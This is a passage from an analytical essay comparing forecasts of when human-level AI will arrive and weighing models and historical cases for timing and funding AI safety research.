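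Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has several AGI questions with different tests, some of which include robotics. Its users' average forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period, according to a graph by 80,000 Hours. The fall may have stopped, as one reader of the AI Futures Project blog reported that the median stood at February 2033 on 4 September 2026, a little over six years away.

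### Individual forecasts side by side

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay that the research group Forethought published in March 2026, Toby Ord argues that a median leaves out most of what a forecaster believes, and he uses several people's forecasts to show this. The table gives four of those forecasts, with Hanson's from his 2019 interview with AI Impacts for comparison.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Estimate |
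|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Early 2025 | AI equivalent to a new country of highly intelligent people | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work | Median 2030; 80 per cent range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Toby Ord | March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of technological progress | Median 2038; 80 per cent range from 2029 to 2126 |
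| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | About 2025 | AI able to do all remote work | Median 2045 |
| Robin Hanson | 2019 | Human-level AI | Probably at least a century, perhaps several |

Ord forecasts one version of transformative AI, which would come later than human-level AI if the world takes time to feel its effects. Some of the eight-year gap between his median and Kokotajlo's may therefore come from their different definitions.

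When Kokotajlo gave the forecast in the table, he thought there was a 10% chance that AI of this kind was more than 25 years away, though people often treat him as the leading example of someone with short timelines. He is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research within a few years. Erdil's curve has the same shape but is spread over more years. The two curves overlapped a good deal in a 2023 comparison, and since then Kokotajlo's has moved later and Erdil's earlier.

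Ord concludes that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree, and anyone who adopts a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the well-informed people whose estimates fall outside it are wrong. A forecaster with much better evidence than everyone else could reasonably ignore this advice, but nobody seems to have such evidence so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that, in one set of forecasts for 2025, people with short timelines did about as well as people with long ones.

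The newest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which last updated them in August 2026. The group forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Its simplest method starts from how much AI speeds up those engineers now. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that they work twice as fast with AI. He assumes that the gain, which is the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months, and he thinks a speed-up of 20 would correspond to an automated coder. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

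The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows well. Starting from a present speed-up of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest credible figure, gives the spring of 2030. Doubling every ten months from his own starting point gives early 2030. One reader objected that making programmers faster is different from replacing them, because a person may still have to decide what to build. Kokotajlo and his colleagues were encouraged that two other methods, which extrapolate AI companies' revenue and the length of task that AI can complete, gave similar dates. But they chose the inputs for all three methods themselves, and admit that they may have been biased towards the answers they already believed.

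According to a reader's comment on the update, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything is now November 2028. The group's forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically possible, so the real date would be later if a government restricted training or a company paused it.

### How Hanson reached a century

Hanson prefers to ask AI researchers who have worked on a particular kind of problem for 20 years how far the work has come in that time, and then to extrapolate. He thinks that asking them when machines will match people is the wrong way to use their knowledge. If researchers in most subfields say they have covered a tenth of the distance to human ability in 20 years, the rest would take 180 years at that rate. He made a calculation of this kind in 2012 and still stood by a timeline of a century or more in 2019.

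Hanson gave AI Impacts a psychological reason for preferring this method. People who think about something distant and abstract rely on simple theories and become overconfident, while people who think about something close to them notice the difficulties. For example, someone may be sure they will have a happy marriage one day but unsure whether their current relationship will last the week. A researcher who says human-level AI is fifty years away is thinking abstractly, but the same researcher knows exactly which problems in their own subfield have resisted every attempt. Hanson saw the gap between the forecast dates for automating tasks and for automating jobs as evidence that the abstract answers are unreliable.

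Hanson was right to distrust these forecasts, since nobody can rely on answers that differ by 69 years when they should be nearly the same. But that doesn't show that the later answer is better. His own method works only if the rate of progress stays the same, and he said that past experience would be irrelevant if the kind of problems, tools or people changed. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers to compare progress in the first and second halves of their time in their own area of AI, which is the sort of close-up question Hanson trusts. Most said that progress had been faster in the second half. The typical respondent had worked in the area for only five years, so the result can't test a 20-year trend, but it is evidence against a constant rate.

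The method also assumes that each subfield progresses separately. Around 2012, researchers in vision, speech and translation were mostly working on different problems with different tools. Large neural networks then improved all of these subfields within a few years, and a single language model can now do work that once belonged to many subfields. A specialist looking back over 20 years of slow progress in one subfield could not have foreseen this.

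### How the forecasts have fared

AI researchers' date for even odds on the "every task" question barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060). Over the next year, as ChatGPT became popular, it moved to 2047, and the date for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power had all moved towards earlier dates over five years. They took this agreement as a stronger signal than any one method alone. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because all the forecasters saw the same new AI systems and many read one another's work.

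Forecasts of human-level AI can't be scored until it arrives, but forecasts of particular achievements can be scored sooner. In 2023 AI researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. About three years later Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had considered a weaker version of this milestone, in which AI only had to help substantially with a solution by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reported on his blog that the most confident quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and the least confident quarter at 30 per cent or less.

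Experts have also underestimated how fast AI would improve at programming. In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 per cent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that results published soon after the survey closed suggested these predictions were much too low. In the spring of 2026 the experts predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Their median prediction was 3.4 hours. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and a new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

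Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for 2025 was mostly right about results on tests related to AI research. Other people have expected advances too early. Hanson recalled that in the 1960s researchers expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median estimate for AI that could replace 99 per cent of remote workers was 2027, and he has since moved it later. His group now estimates that AI has advanced at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, China also pools its AI companies' work in a national project by the middle of 2026, which hasn't happened as far as the group knows. It will be another year before Amodei's predicted dates have passed.

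Helen Toner, whom Ord quotes, says that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, while people with long timelines saw no sign that it would come in the next 30. Now, she says, many prominent sceptics also expect it in 10 or 20 years.

Hanson's forecast of a century hasn't been proved wrong, and for a long time only the arrival of human-level AI could do that. But much of the support he gave for it no longer holds. In 2019 he said he would be very surprised to find anyone with broad experience of AI who thought it was close to human level, and such people now run some of the leading AI companies. Still, Ord puts about a 10 per cent chance on more than a hundred years, and the median expert on the institute's panel gives a 20 per cent chance that the panel won't have agreed by 2100 that human-level AI exists. On this evidence, a person can reasonably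 give a century some probability, but less than half.

### Whether experts would see it coming

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not expect a clear signal that it is time to start work on AI safety. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of those who were alone reported the smoke, but only one in ten did when they were with two actors who ignored it. In his view, a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, and nothing will do the same for acting on AI. He expected experts to go on saying that human-level AI is decades away until shortly before it comes.

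He supported this with two stories. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years off, but they flew in 1903. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he ran the first one in 1942.

Both stories have a basis in fact, but they are weaker than they sound. Wright told his in a 1908 speech, joking about his own bad forecasting. He had made the prediction after a disappointing season of glider trials, and within months the brothers had built a wind tunnel and were getting much better data. The Fermi story comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and then told their colleague Isidor Rabi that he meant 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi was speaking before anyone had measured how many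 neutrons uranium gives off when it splits, and he helped to measure them that spring. Szilard had patented the idea of a chain reaction in 1934.

Both men changed their minds well before the event because they were doing the experiments. Outsiders had less chance to, since few people followed the Wrights' work closely and Fermi's reactor was a wartime secret. This fits a more careful point in Yudkowsky's essay, that people who don't see a leading project's results can't forecast its success.

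Yudkowsky's stories can't show how often a breakthrough soon follows a gloomy prediction, because he chose them for that outcome. A fair count would include every time an expert said "fifty years" and was right, or was too hopeful. He accepted that people had been saying "fifty years" about AI for decades without a breakthrough following. Two cases are enough to refute the claim that experts would certainly notice in time, but they can't be used to estimate how likely it is that human-level AI is near. The survey record is better evidence because researchers wrote down their predictions before anyone knew the results. In those surveys, a large group of experts changed its estimate by one year over six years, and then by 13 years in one year.

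This is a problem for Hanson's core group, whose main job would be to tell everyone else when to start. Its members would at least be close to the research, as Fermi was. But if AI companies keep their best systems private, a group outside them could be as poorly placed to judge the timing as the physicists who didn't know about Fermi's reactor.

### What a planner can use

Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the credible range to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. If experts put the chance of an eruption next year at 20 per cent, the mayor can't act as though there will be no eruption just because that is more likely. He also can't wait for the experts to agree, because they may not agree until the eruption starts.

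Planners need to estimate the chance that human-level AI will come before a piece of work is finished. Ord puts about a 20 per cent chance on transformative AI within five years, so he would still write a book that needs five years to have an effect, but would discount its value by 20 per cent. His median is 12 years away, so a new field that needed 12 years to mature would have an even chance of being ready in time. Ord reports that Kokotajlo puts 63 per cent of his probability on the current and next American presidential terms, which end in January 2033. On those figures, the same field would very probably be too late.

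Ord thinks governments and universities should do more to prepare for an early date. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety may have focused too much on early dates and neglected work that takes five years or more, such as founding a research field, training students or doing foundational research. He guesses that someone whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time. He also thinks people should rely less on the companies and politicians who matter today, because different ones may matter by 2035. How much of the total effort should go to preparing for each date also depends on how much that work would achieve, which can't be determined from forecasts of dates.

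Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners do with wars they think unlikely, and deciding in advance which developments would change the plan. Their examples include AI that can complete on its own software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that does more than half of AI research. Either could happen years before human-level AI shows up in the job statistics that Hanson proposed to watch, but outsiders can't measure AI's share of AI research without the AI companies' help.

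## Mathematical models of when to do the work

Several researchers have built models to estimate how much safety work would achieve if human-level AI came early or late. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the models are more useful for finding out which guesses matter than for their estimates.

### Work for early AI and work for late AI

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared two kinds of safety research. One would help if human-level AI came within 20 years, and the other if it came in 20 to 70 years. Almost everyone he knew of thought the later period much more likely. He argued that the early period might still deserve more attention, because far fewer people would have had time to work on it.

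His argument depends on how the chance of success rises with effort. Suppose researchers will solve a problem once they have put in a certain amount of work, but nobody knows the amount even to the nearest factor of ten. It might be 10 researcher-years or 10,000. A planner with no reason to prefer any part of that range can give a one-third chance to each factor of ten: 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000. If the range runs from x to y, the chance that z researcher-years will be enough is then

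ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x).

Success therefore rises with the logarithm of effort, so every doubling of effort adds the same amount. In this example, a doubling adds 10 percentage points, whether from 20 researcher-years to 40 or from 2,000 to 4,000. One extra year adds about 0.7 percentage points when the total is 20, but only 0.007 when the total is 2,000. The value of an extra year is inversely proportional to the total work that everyone will do before the deadline.

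Cotton-Barratt gave cases where the formula fails. If a job includes 1,000 years of routine work plus a part of unknown difficulty, no one can finish it with only 999 years of work. If people already know a slow method that takes 100,000 years, success is certain after that much work. The formula also doesn't count partial solutions, though he argued in a later essay that returns may be roughly logarithmic across a whole research field too.

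He used this result in a model of the direct value of work. In the model, the value of work for early AI divided by the value of work for late AI is the product of three ratios. The first is the chance of early AI divided by the chance of late AI. The second is the relevance of today's work to early AI divided by its relevance to late AI, which allows for nearsightedness. The third is the total effort people will have made by the deadline if AI comes late, divided by the total if it comes early.

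The direct-value model assumes that today's work has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, so he also built a growth model, which assumes that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially until the deadline. In this model, adding 1 per cent to the work done so far makes the total 1 per cent larger at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that 1 per cent adds the same chance of success however large the total has become, so the benefit doesn't depend on when the deadline comes. An extra researcher-year matters more in a smaller field, because it is a larger share of the work already done.

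Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the inputs. After a discussion, eight of them estimated the relative chance of early AI, and he collected five estimates of each of the other inputs. The table gives the range of estimates and the product of each column.

| Input or result | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of early AI ÷ chance of late AI | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
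| Relevance of today's work to early AI ÷ its relevance to late AI | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total effort by a late deadline ÷ total by an early one | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Past work on late AI ÷ past work on early AI | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Direct-value model: value of early-AI work ÷ value of late-AI work | 0.12 | 3.3 | 153 |
| Growth model: value of early-AI work ÷ value of late-AI work | 0.17 | 0.66 | 17 |

With the median inputs, the direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so work for early AI is worth about three times as much as work for late AI. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work for late AI is worth about 1.5 times as much as work for early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two. He concluded that neither kind of work was hundreds of times better than the other, and weakly favoured doing more for early AI.

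The estimates barely support even that. In the direct-value model, the lowest inputs make work for late AI eight times as valuable as work for early AI, and the highest make work for early AI 153 times as valuable. Probably no one gave all the lowest or all the highest estimates, so the real disagreement was narrower. But Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the answer, even though they all worked at the same institute.

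Cotton-Barratt also thought that people might neglect the possibility that AI comes early, because someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1 per cent chance will very probably look foolish afterwards. In the comments on *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, his announcement of the paper, a reader asked what such work would consist of. Cotton-Barratt suggested studying the designs most likely to lead to AI, finding ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values, but he admitted that all of these might turn out to be useless.

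The inputs have changed greatly since 2015. Someone who now thinks human-level AI is as likely to come in the next 20 years as in the following 50 would replace 0.22 with 1. With the other medians unchanged, the direct-value model would then give 15 and the growth model 3, both favouring work for early AI. But the other inputs have very likely changed too, since thousands of researchers now study systems that already exist. If people have done five times as much work for early AI as for late AI, the growth model gives 0.2, which makes slow research for a late date worth five times as much as work for early AI. The argument for early AI in 2015 was that few people were working on it, and that may now be an argument for late AI.

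### Better tools and the wait calculation

Cotton-Barratt's relevance ratio accounts for the risk that researchers choose the wrong problem, but his models leave out another advantage of waiting, the better tools that later researchers will have. A team that starts late with much faster tools may finish before one that starts today.

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, studied when a crew should leave for Barnard's Star, six light years away. A faster ship may overtake a crew that leaves too early, but a crew that waits too long will arrive after one that has already left. His answer, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), is that if growth continues at about 1.4 per cent a year, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, when the journey would take 145 years.

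A half-joking paper from 1999 has simpler mathematics. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take N months on a computer bought today, and the buyer waits s months, it will finish after

s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

The total time, including the wait, is shortest when researchers wait until the calculation would take 26 months, which is 18 divided by the natural logarithm of 2. Any calculation that would take less than that should start at once. If a calculation would take 41 months, the researchers can wait a year, buy a better machine, and finish three months sooner than if they had started immediately.

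The same method works for a project that needs 100 years of work at today's speed, with tools that get 5 per cent faster each year. If the team can't change tools once it has started, it should wait until the project would take 20 years (1 ÷ 0.05). That happens after 32 years, so the project ends in year 52. If the team started today, the project would take 100 years.

But a research team can usually adopt new tools as it goes. If it starts now, it works at today's speed at first and 5 per cent faster each year after that. After T years it has done 20 × (e^(0.05T) − 1) years' worth of work at today's speed. This reaches 100 after 36 years, when e^(0.05T) is 6. The team finishes 16 years before a team that can't change tools, even if that team starts at the best possible time.

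| Start after | Finish if the team keeps its first tools | Finish if it adopts new tools as it goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | Year 100 | Year 36 |
| 10 years | Year 71 | Year 38 |
| 20 years | Year 57 | Year 41 |
| 32 years | Year 52 | Year 46 |

Research resembles the last column because its results don't tie people to old equipment. A mathematician who proved a theorem with pen and paper can prove the next one with AI, and the first theorem is still true. A spaceship, by contrast, can't change its engine halfway to Barnard's Star. Early researchers also train the people who will use the later tools.

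Some research does go out of date. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guessed that if human-level AI arrived in 2050, 1 to 30 per cent of the research on 2022's language models would still be useful. Like Kennedy's crew, researchers who study the faults of one particular system risk being overtaken by later progress.

AI companies also face the wait calculation when they train a model. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) calculated in *The longest training run* that companies should not train a large model for more than 14 or 15 months, because a rival who started later with better hardware and algorithms would overtake them. Epoch AI later put the limit at about nine months. It also noted that companies can probably add new chips during a run with some engineering effort, which removes part of the reason to wait.

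A team that can adopt new tools always finishes sooner if it starts sooner, but the table also partly supports Hanson. A team that starts today finishes only two years before one that starts in ten years, and it pays about eight more years of salaries. It does just 13 per cent of the work in its first ten years. Finishing earlier matters only if human-level AI arrives during those two years. If the chance of its arrival is 2 per cent a year, starting today raises the chance of being ready by 4 percentage points.

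These figures assume that better tools speed up everything. If some steps need years of thought or argument that no tool shortens, each year of delay in starting those steps delays their completion by a full year. Ord's serial depth, the number of steps that people must take in order, therefore determines how much a late start delays the work. The figures also assume steady improvement. According to his abstract, Kennedy thought it unlikely that a single discovery would speed up travel so much that waiting for it made sense. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, quotes his reason: overall growth is the sum of many connected fields, and one discovery rarely changes the total much. AI that does research could be an exception, since it would speed up many fields at once.

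### Paying to keep an option open

A funder who waits may also learn which research is worth paying for. The economists Arrow and Fisher worked out the value of this kind of waiting for decisions such as whether to develop wild land, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Developers can always build later on land that was left alone, but nobody can restore the land once they have built on it.

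For example, suppose a dam is equally likely to turn out $100 million better or $60 million worse than leaving a valley alone. Building it gains $20 million on average, so a planner who will never learn more should build it. If the planner will know the answer in ten years, he can wait and build only in the good case, which gains an average of $50 million (half of $100 million). The $30 million difference is the option value. He should build now only if ten extra years of the dam are worth more than that.

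Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a similar result in their 1994 book on business investment. In their example, a firm can build a factory now or wait to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. They compared the chance to invest later with a call option, which gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that the two theories are mathematically the same. In both, the option value is the average result of choosing after the facts are known, minus the best average result of choosing beforehand. It can't be negative, and it comes entirely from learning. An OECD chapter lists the same three conditions for option value to apply: uncertainty, a step that people can't undo, and a chance to learn more.

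Waiting to fund AI safety can be valuable if the funder will learn something useful in the meantime, because nobody can get a spent grant back. But missing a deadline is also irreversible, and breaking up a team very often is too. Funding a core group can therefore also be an option, in which the funder pays a modest amount each year to be able to expand the field quickly when people see that human-level AI is coming.

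An invented case shows when this is a good purchase. Suppose twelve researchers cost $3 million a year, or $60 million over 20 years. Without them, the lead time after a clear warning would be eight years. With them it would be four, because they have already trained some successors and ruled out some bad ideas. What the funder gets for the money depends on how much warning there is:

- If the warning comes more than eight years ahead, a field that starts from nothing is ready in time anyway, and the group saves nothing in lead time.
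- If it comes between four and eight years ahead, the field is ready only because the group existed.
- If it comes less than four years ahead, the field is late in either case, and only the group's direct results can help.

Suppose the chance of a warning between four and eight years ahead is 20 per cent. The group then pays for itself if being ready is worth more than $300 million ($60 million ÷ 0.2). If the chance were 1 per cent, being ready would have to be worth more than $6 billion. Both thresholds are low for preventing a global catastrophe. Cryptographers similarly compare the time they need with the time they have, using a rule called Mosca's inequality.

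The weakest input is the four years saved, because nobody has measured how much a small group shortens the lead time. If the group shortens it only from eight years to six, and the 20 per cent is spread evenly over the four years, the chance that the group makes the difference falls to 10 per cent and the bar rises to $600 million. The case also gives little reason to hire many more people. A hundred researchers at the same cost per person would require $500 million over 20 years, and the extra $440 million would be wasted unless they cut the lead time further or produced more direct results.

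Funders who expect human-level AI to be a century away have to pay for much longer, but the yearly cost is still small. An endowment of $100 million that earns 3 per cent a year after inflation would pay for the twelve researchers indefinitely. Since thousands of people already work on AI safety, funders have largely bought the option for research on present systems. The calculation now applies better to neglected lines of research that could end if a few people left, such as MIRI's mathematics.

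Developers could also lengthen a short warning by pausing. Bostrom (2026) modelled when they should launch superintelligence to best serve people alive today. For many inputs, the best plan was to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Even a well-run pause would be short, so an existing research team could use it far better than people who first had to learn the subject.

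### How fast to spend the money

Funders who accept that some work should start now still have to decide how much to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model has one funder who controls all the philanthropic money for AI risk. The funder can save it, spend it on research, or spend it on gaining influence over AI developers. Savings grow by 20 per cent a year at first, slowing towards 8.5 per cent. Doubling a year's research budget raises the amount learned that year by only 23 per cent, so spending everything at once is wasteful. Old research loses about 3 per cent of its value each year, and half of any influence is gone in less than three years.

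Research and influence together make up the funder's preparedness. As preparedness grows, the chance that AI goes well rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again near the top. A computer searches for the spending plan with the highest average chance of success across all the dates in the funder's timeline.

In most cases the best plan was to spend between 5 and 35 per cent of the money each year in the 2020s. Cook and Corlouer estimated that real funders were spending at most 3 per cent. The best rate was highest for a funder who thought safety was hard and that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2030. For a funder who thought safety was just as hard but expected an even chance only by 2050, the best rate was about 6.5 per cent. The S-shaped curve explains much of the difference. A funder on its flat lower part gains little by spending a bit more now, so with plenty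 of time it is better to save and reach the steep part later.

Choosing the right spending rate matters much less if AI comes late. Cook and Corlouer compared their best plans with spending a steady 4 per cent a year. The best plan did 39 per cent better when they assumed an even chance of AI by 2030 and a problem of medium difficulty, but less than 2 per cent better when they assumed an even chance by 2050 and a hard problem. At least in this model, someone who holds the second set of views loses very little by spending somewhat too early or too late.

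The model also bears on Hanson's plan to save most of the effort until people see clear signs. Cook and Corlouer added a warning shortly before human-level AI arrives. If the funder could spend a tenth of the money in the last six months, the results were 36 per cent better than with no warning. The warning also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, which they had not expected. A likely reason is their assumption that each doubling of earlier research makes last-minute research 23 per cent more productive, while doubling the last-minute budget adds less than 4 per cent. This assumption is a numerical version of Byrnes's view of last-minute research, so the model isn't independent evidence for that view.

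Cook's model needs about 40 inputs, and he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". One input shows how risky saving can be. In October 2022, he estimated that the effective altruism movement had $32.3 billion, counting the $17 billion fortune of an outside donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, as part of a growing fund. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the next month, and more than half of the fund vanished almost at once.

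Cook later replaced the single guesses with ranges and ran the model many times. The best fixed rate was then 4 to 6 per cent a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. These rates are still above 3 per cent, but far below 35. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model, which it describes as incorrect, and never finds a best rate above 5 per cent a year, even with an early date for human-level AI.

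Cook and Corlouer thought the biggest weakness of their model was that it leaves out research funded by others, especially if AI comes late. If governments and companies do most of the work in the end, one philanthropist's timing makes little difference. This omission has become more serious since 2022 as the field has grown. In another version of the model, the funder builds up people and skills, then uses them in a burst of direct work. The greatest effort in that version began after the single most likely date for human-level AI. A reader of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether this was a reason to reject the model. The result follows from the assumption that the movement grows quickly, which makes waiting another year look attractive for too long. A planner who doubts that the growth will continue should ignore this result.

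### How much safety is worth buying

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked what share of its income a country should spend each year to reduce a single future risk that AI kills everyone. The answer depends on the size of the risk, how much spending lowers it, and the value of the lives at stake. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, or around 180 times what the average American consumes in a year.

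Jones's first, cautious estimate assumes that the risk is 1 per cent and that spending 1 per cent more on safety lowers it by only 0.01 per cent of its size. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, so the country should spend roughly 1.8 per cent of its income on safety. In his main case, a 1 per cent risk arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's national income would remove a quarter of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 per cent of income every year for ten years.

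Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of income, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones now puts the right amount at 1 per cent or more of American income, which is over $310 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without special concern for the far future, justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes.

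By the same measure, the $300 million threshold for the twelve researchers equals the value of 30 lives. Almost any useful reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe would be worth more. It is harder to tell whether the money would reduce the risk at all, and Jones had no data on that. His simulations assume that spending one year's national income would remove between 0 and 99 per cent of the avoidable risk, with every value equally likely.

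Nearsightedness makes this assumption especially doubtful for early work. In Jones's model, spending is worthwhile only if the product of three numbers is greater than 1: the share of avoidable risk that a year's income would remove, the number of years, and the value of removing all the avoidable risk, measured in years of income. In his main case the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. Ord guessed that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Dividing 3 by 10 gives 0.3, which is below 1, so the best amount to spend would be nothing.

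A person can reject spending billions on early research and still want a dozen people to try, because the two ways of modelling research disagree about the value of the first few researchers. In Jones's model, the first million dollars reduces the risk only slightly more than the second million. In Cotton-Barratt's model, returns are logarithmic, so the first few researchers on a problem that might turn out to be easy are worth far more than those who join later.

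Jones's argument also weakens the further away the danger is, because he counts only people alive now. He values the life of a 40-year-old at $10 million today, but at $7.5 million for a danger ten years away, because by then the person will have 30 years left to live instead of 40. By the same reasoning, the value falls to zero for a danger 40 years away. If human-level AI is a century off, nearly all the benefit goes to people not yet born, and the case for spending depends on caring about them. Jones found that even modest concern for one future generation raised the best amount to spend from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent when the danger was ten years away.

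### Where effort counts most

The most recent of these estimates compare specific dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (research note, January 2026) considers three dates by which AI might do all the work of AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The note estimates how much good a person could do if a given date turned out to be right, setting aside how likely that date is.

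The value of work to prevent an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how well the future would go without a takeover. People often argue that scenarios where human-level AI arrives early matter most, because the risk is higher and fewer people are prepared. Forethought pointed out that the value of a future without a takeover might also depend on when human-level AI arrives. Two of its researchers estimated the chance of a very good future by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes power, that no other catastrophe happens, that enough of the people in charge have good values, and that those people reason and cooperate well.

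One researcher's results were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. The other's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The results differ by a factor of three to five, mostly because the researchers disagree about how many people have good enough values, but both researchers rate 2035 highest. On these figures, a future saved in 2035 is worth 29 to 54 per cent more than one saved in 2027. The main drawback of 2027 was a greater risk that a few people would seize power during very rapid progress, while for 2045 it was that authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more control over AI. The 0.14 appears to be slightly too low, since the four probabilities given for it multiply to about 0.16, but correcting it doesn't change the order.

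Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore aim at 2027 only if she could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. Forethought believed that experienced researchers who can start at once might well manage this, because there would be no time to train others. It advised funders to aim closer to 2035, since money is hard to spend well in a hurry and might later pay for large numbers of AI researchers. For work on making the future better if AI doesn't take over, it tentatively favoured 2045, because humanity is more likely to get through safely if it has longer to prepare.

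To turn this into a plan, a person has to weight each case by its probability. If she thinks the 2035 case is twice as likely as the 2027 case, the 2027 case is the better target only if she can achieve 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case. The end of 2027 is also now only a year away, so a project that takes two years can't help in that case.

One of the two researchers called many of the numbers "illegible guesses", and both said they might have rated 2027 highest on a different day. The estimates also depend on political judgements about China and the United States that many people would dispute. The point about counting the value of the future is sound whatever the numbers, but a factor of 1.3 or 1.5 is too small to settle a choice between careers when the inputs are this uncertain.

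Forethought did not consider dates after 2045, so its estimates don't directly apply to the view that human-level AI is a century away. But it argued that putting off all the work that is useful only if human-level AI comes late would have a downside. One example is building a strong AI safety field in China, which would probably take many years and would matter most if Chinese developers were in the lead when human-level AI arrived.

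## Historical cases of early work on distant dangers

The models in the last section depend on guesses about how much early research achieves. History is another source of evidence, because a few people have worked on a danger long before it could do harm. There are few such cases, and most differ from AI safety in important ways.

### A search for early action

Alexander Berger, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, listed features of AI safety that made it look unpromising to him. The danger was new, few prominent scientists were worried about it, and predicting it took complicated reasoning. Researchers would be working fifteen years or more ahead, on solutions with no other use, and would get little feedback about whether they were succeeding. In *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), AI Impacts asks why so few successful efforts seem to have had these features. The shortage of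 successes is a reason for pessimism about AI safety if many people made such efforts and failed, but not if hardly anyone tried.

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) covers 20 possible cases of people acting a decade or more before a problem arrived. The organisation found them by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty for good suggestions. Rick Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each case, scoring it from 0 to 10 on each of Berger's six criteria and on the severity of the threat. He then took a weighted average in which the number of years in advance had a weight of 20 out of 44 and the lack of feedback had 10, so together they made up about two thirds of the total weight.

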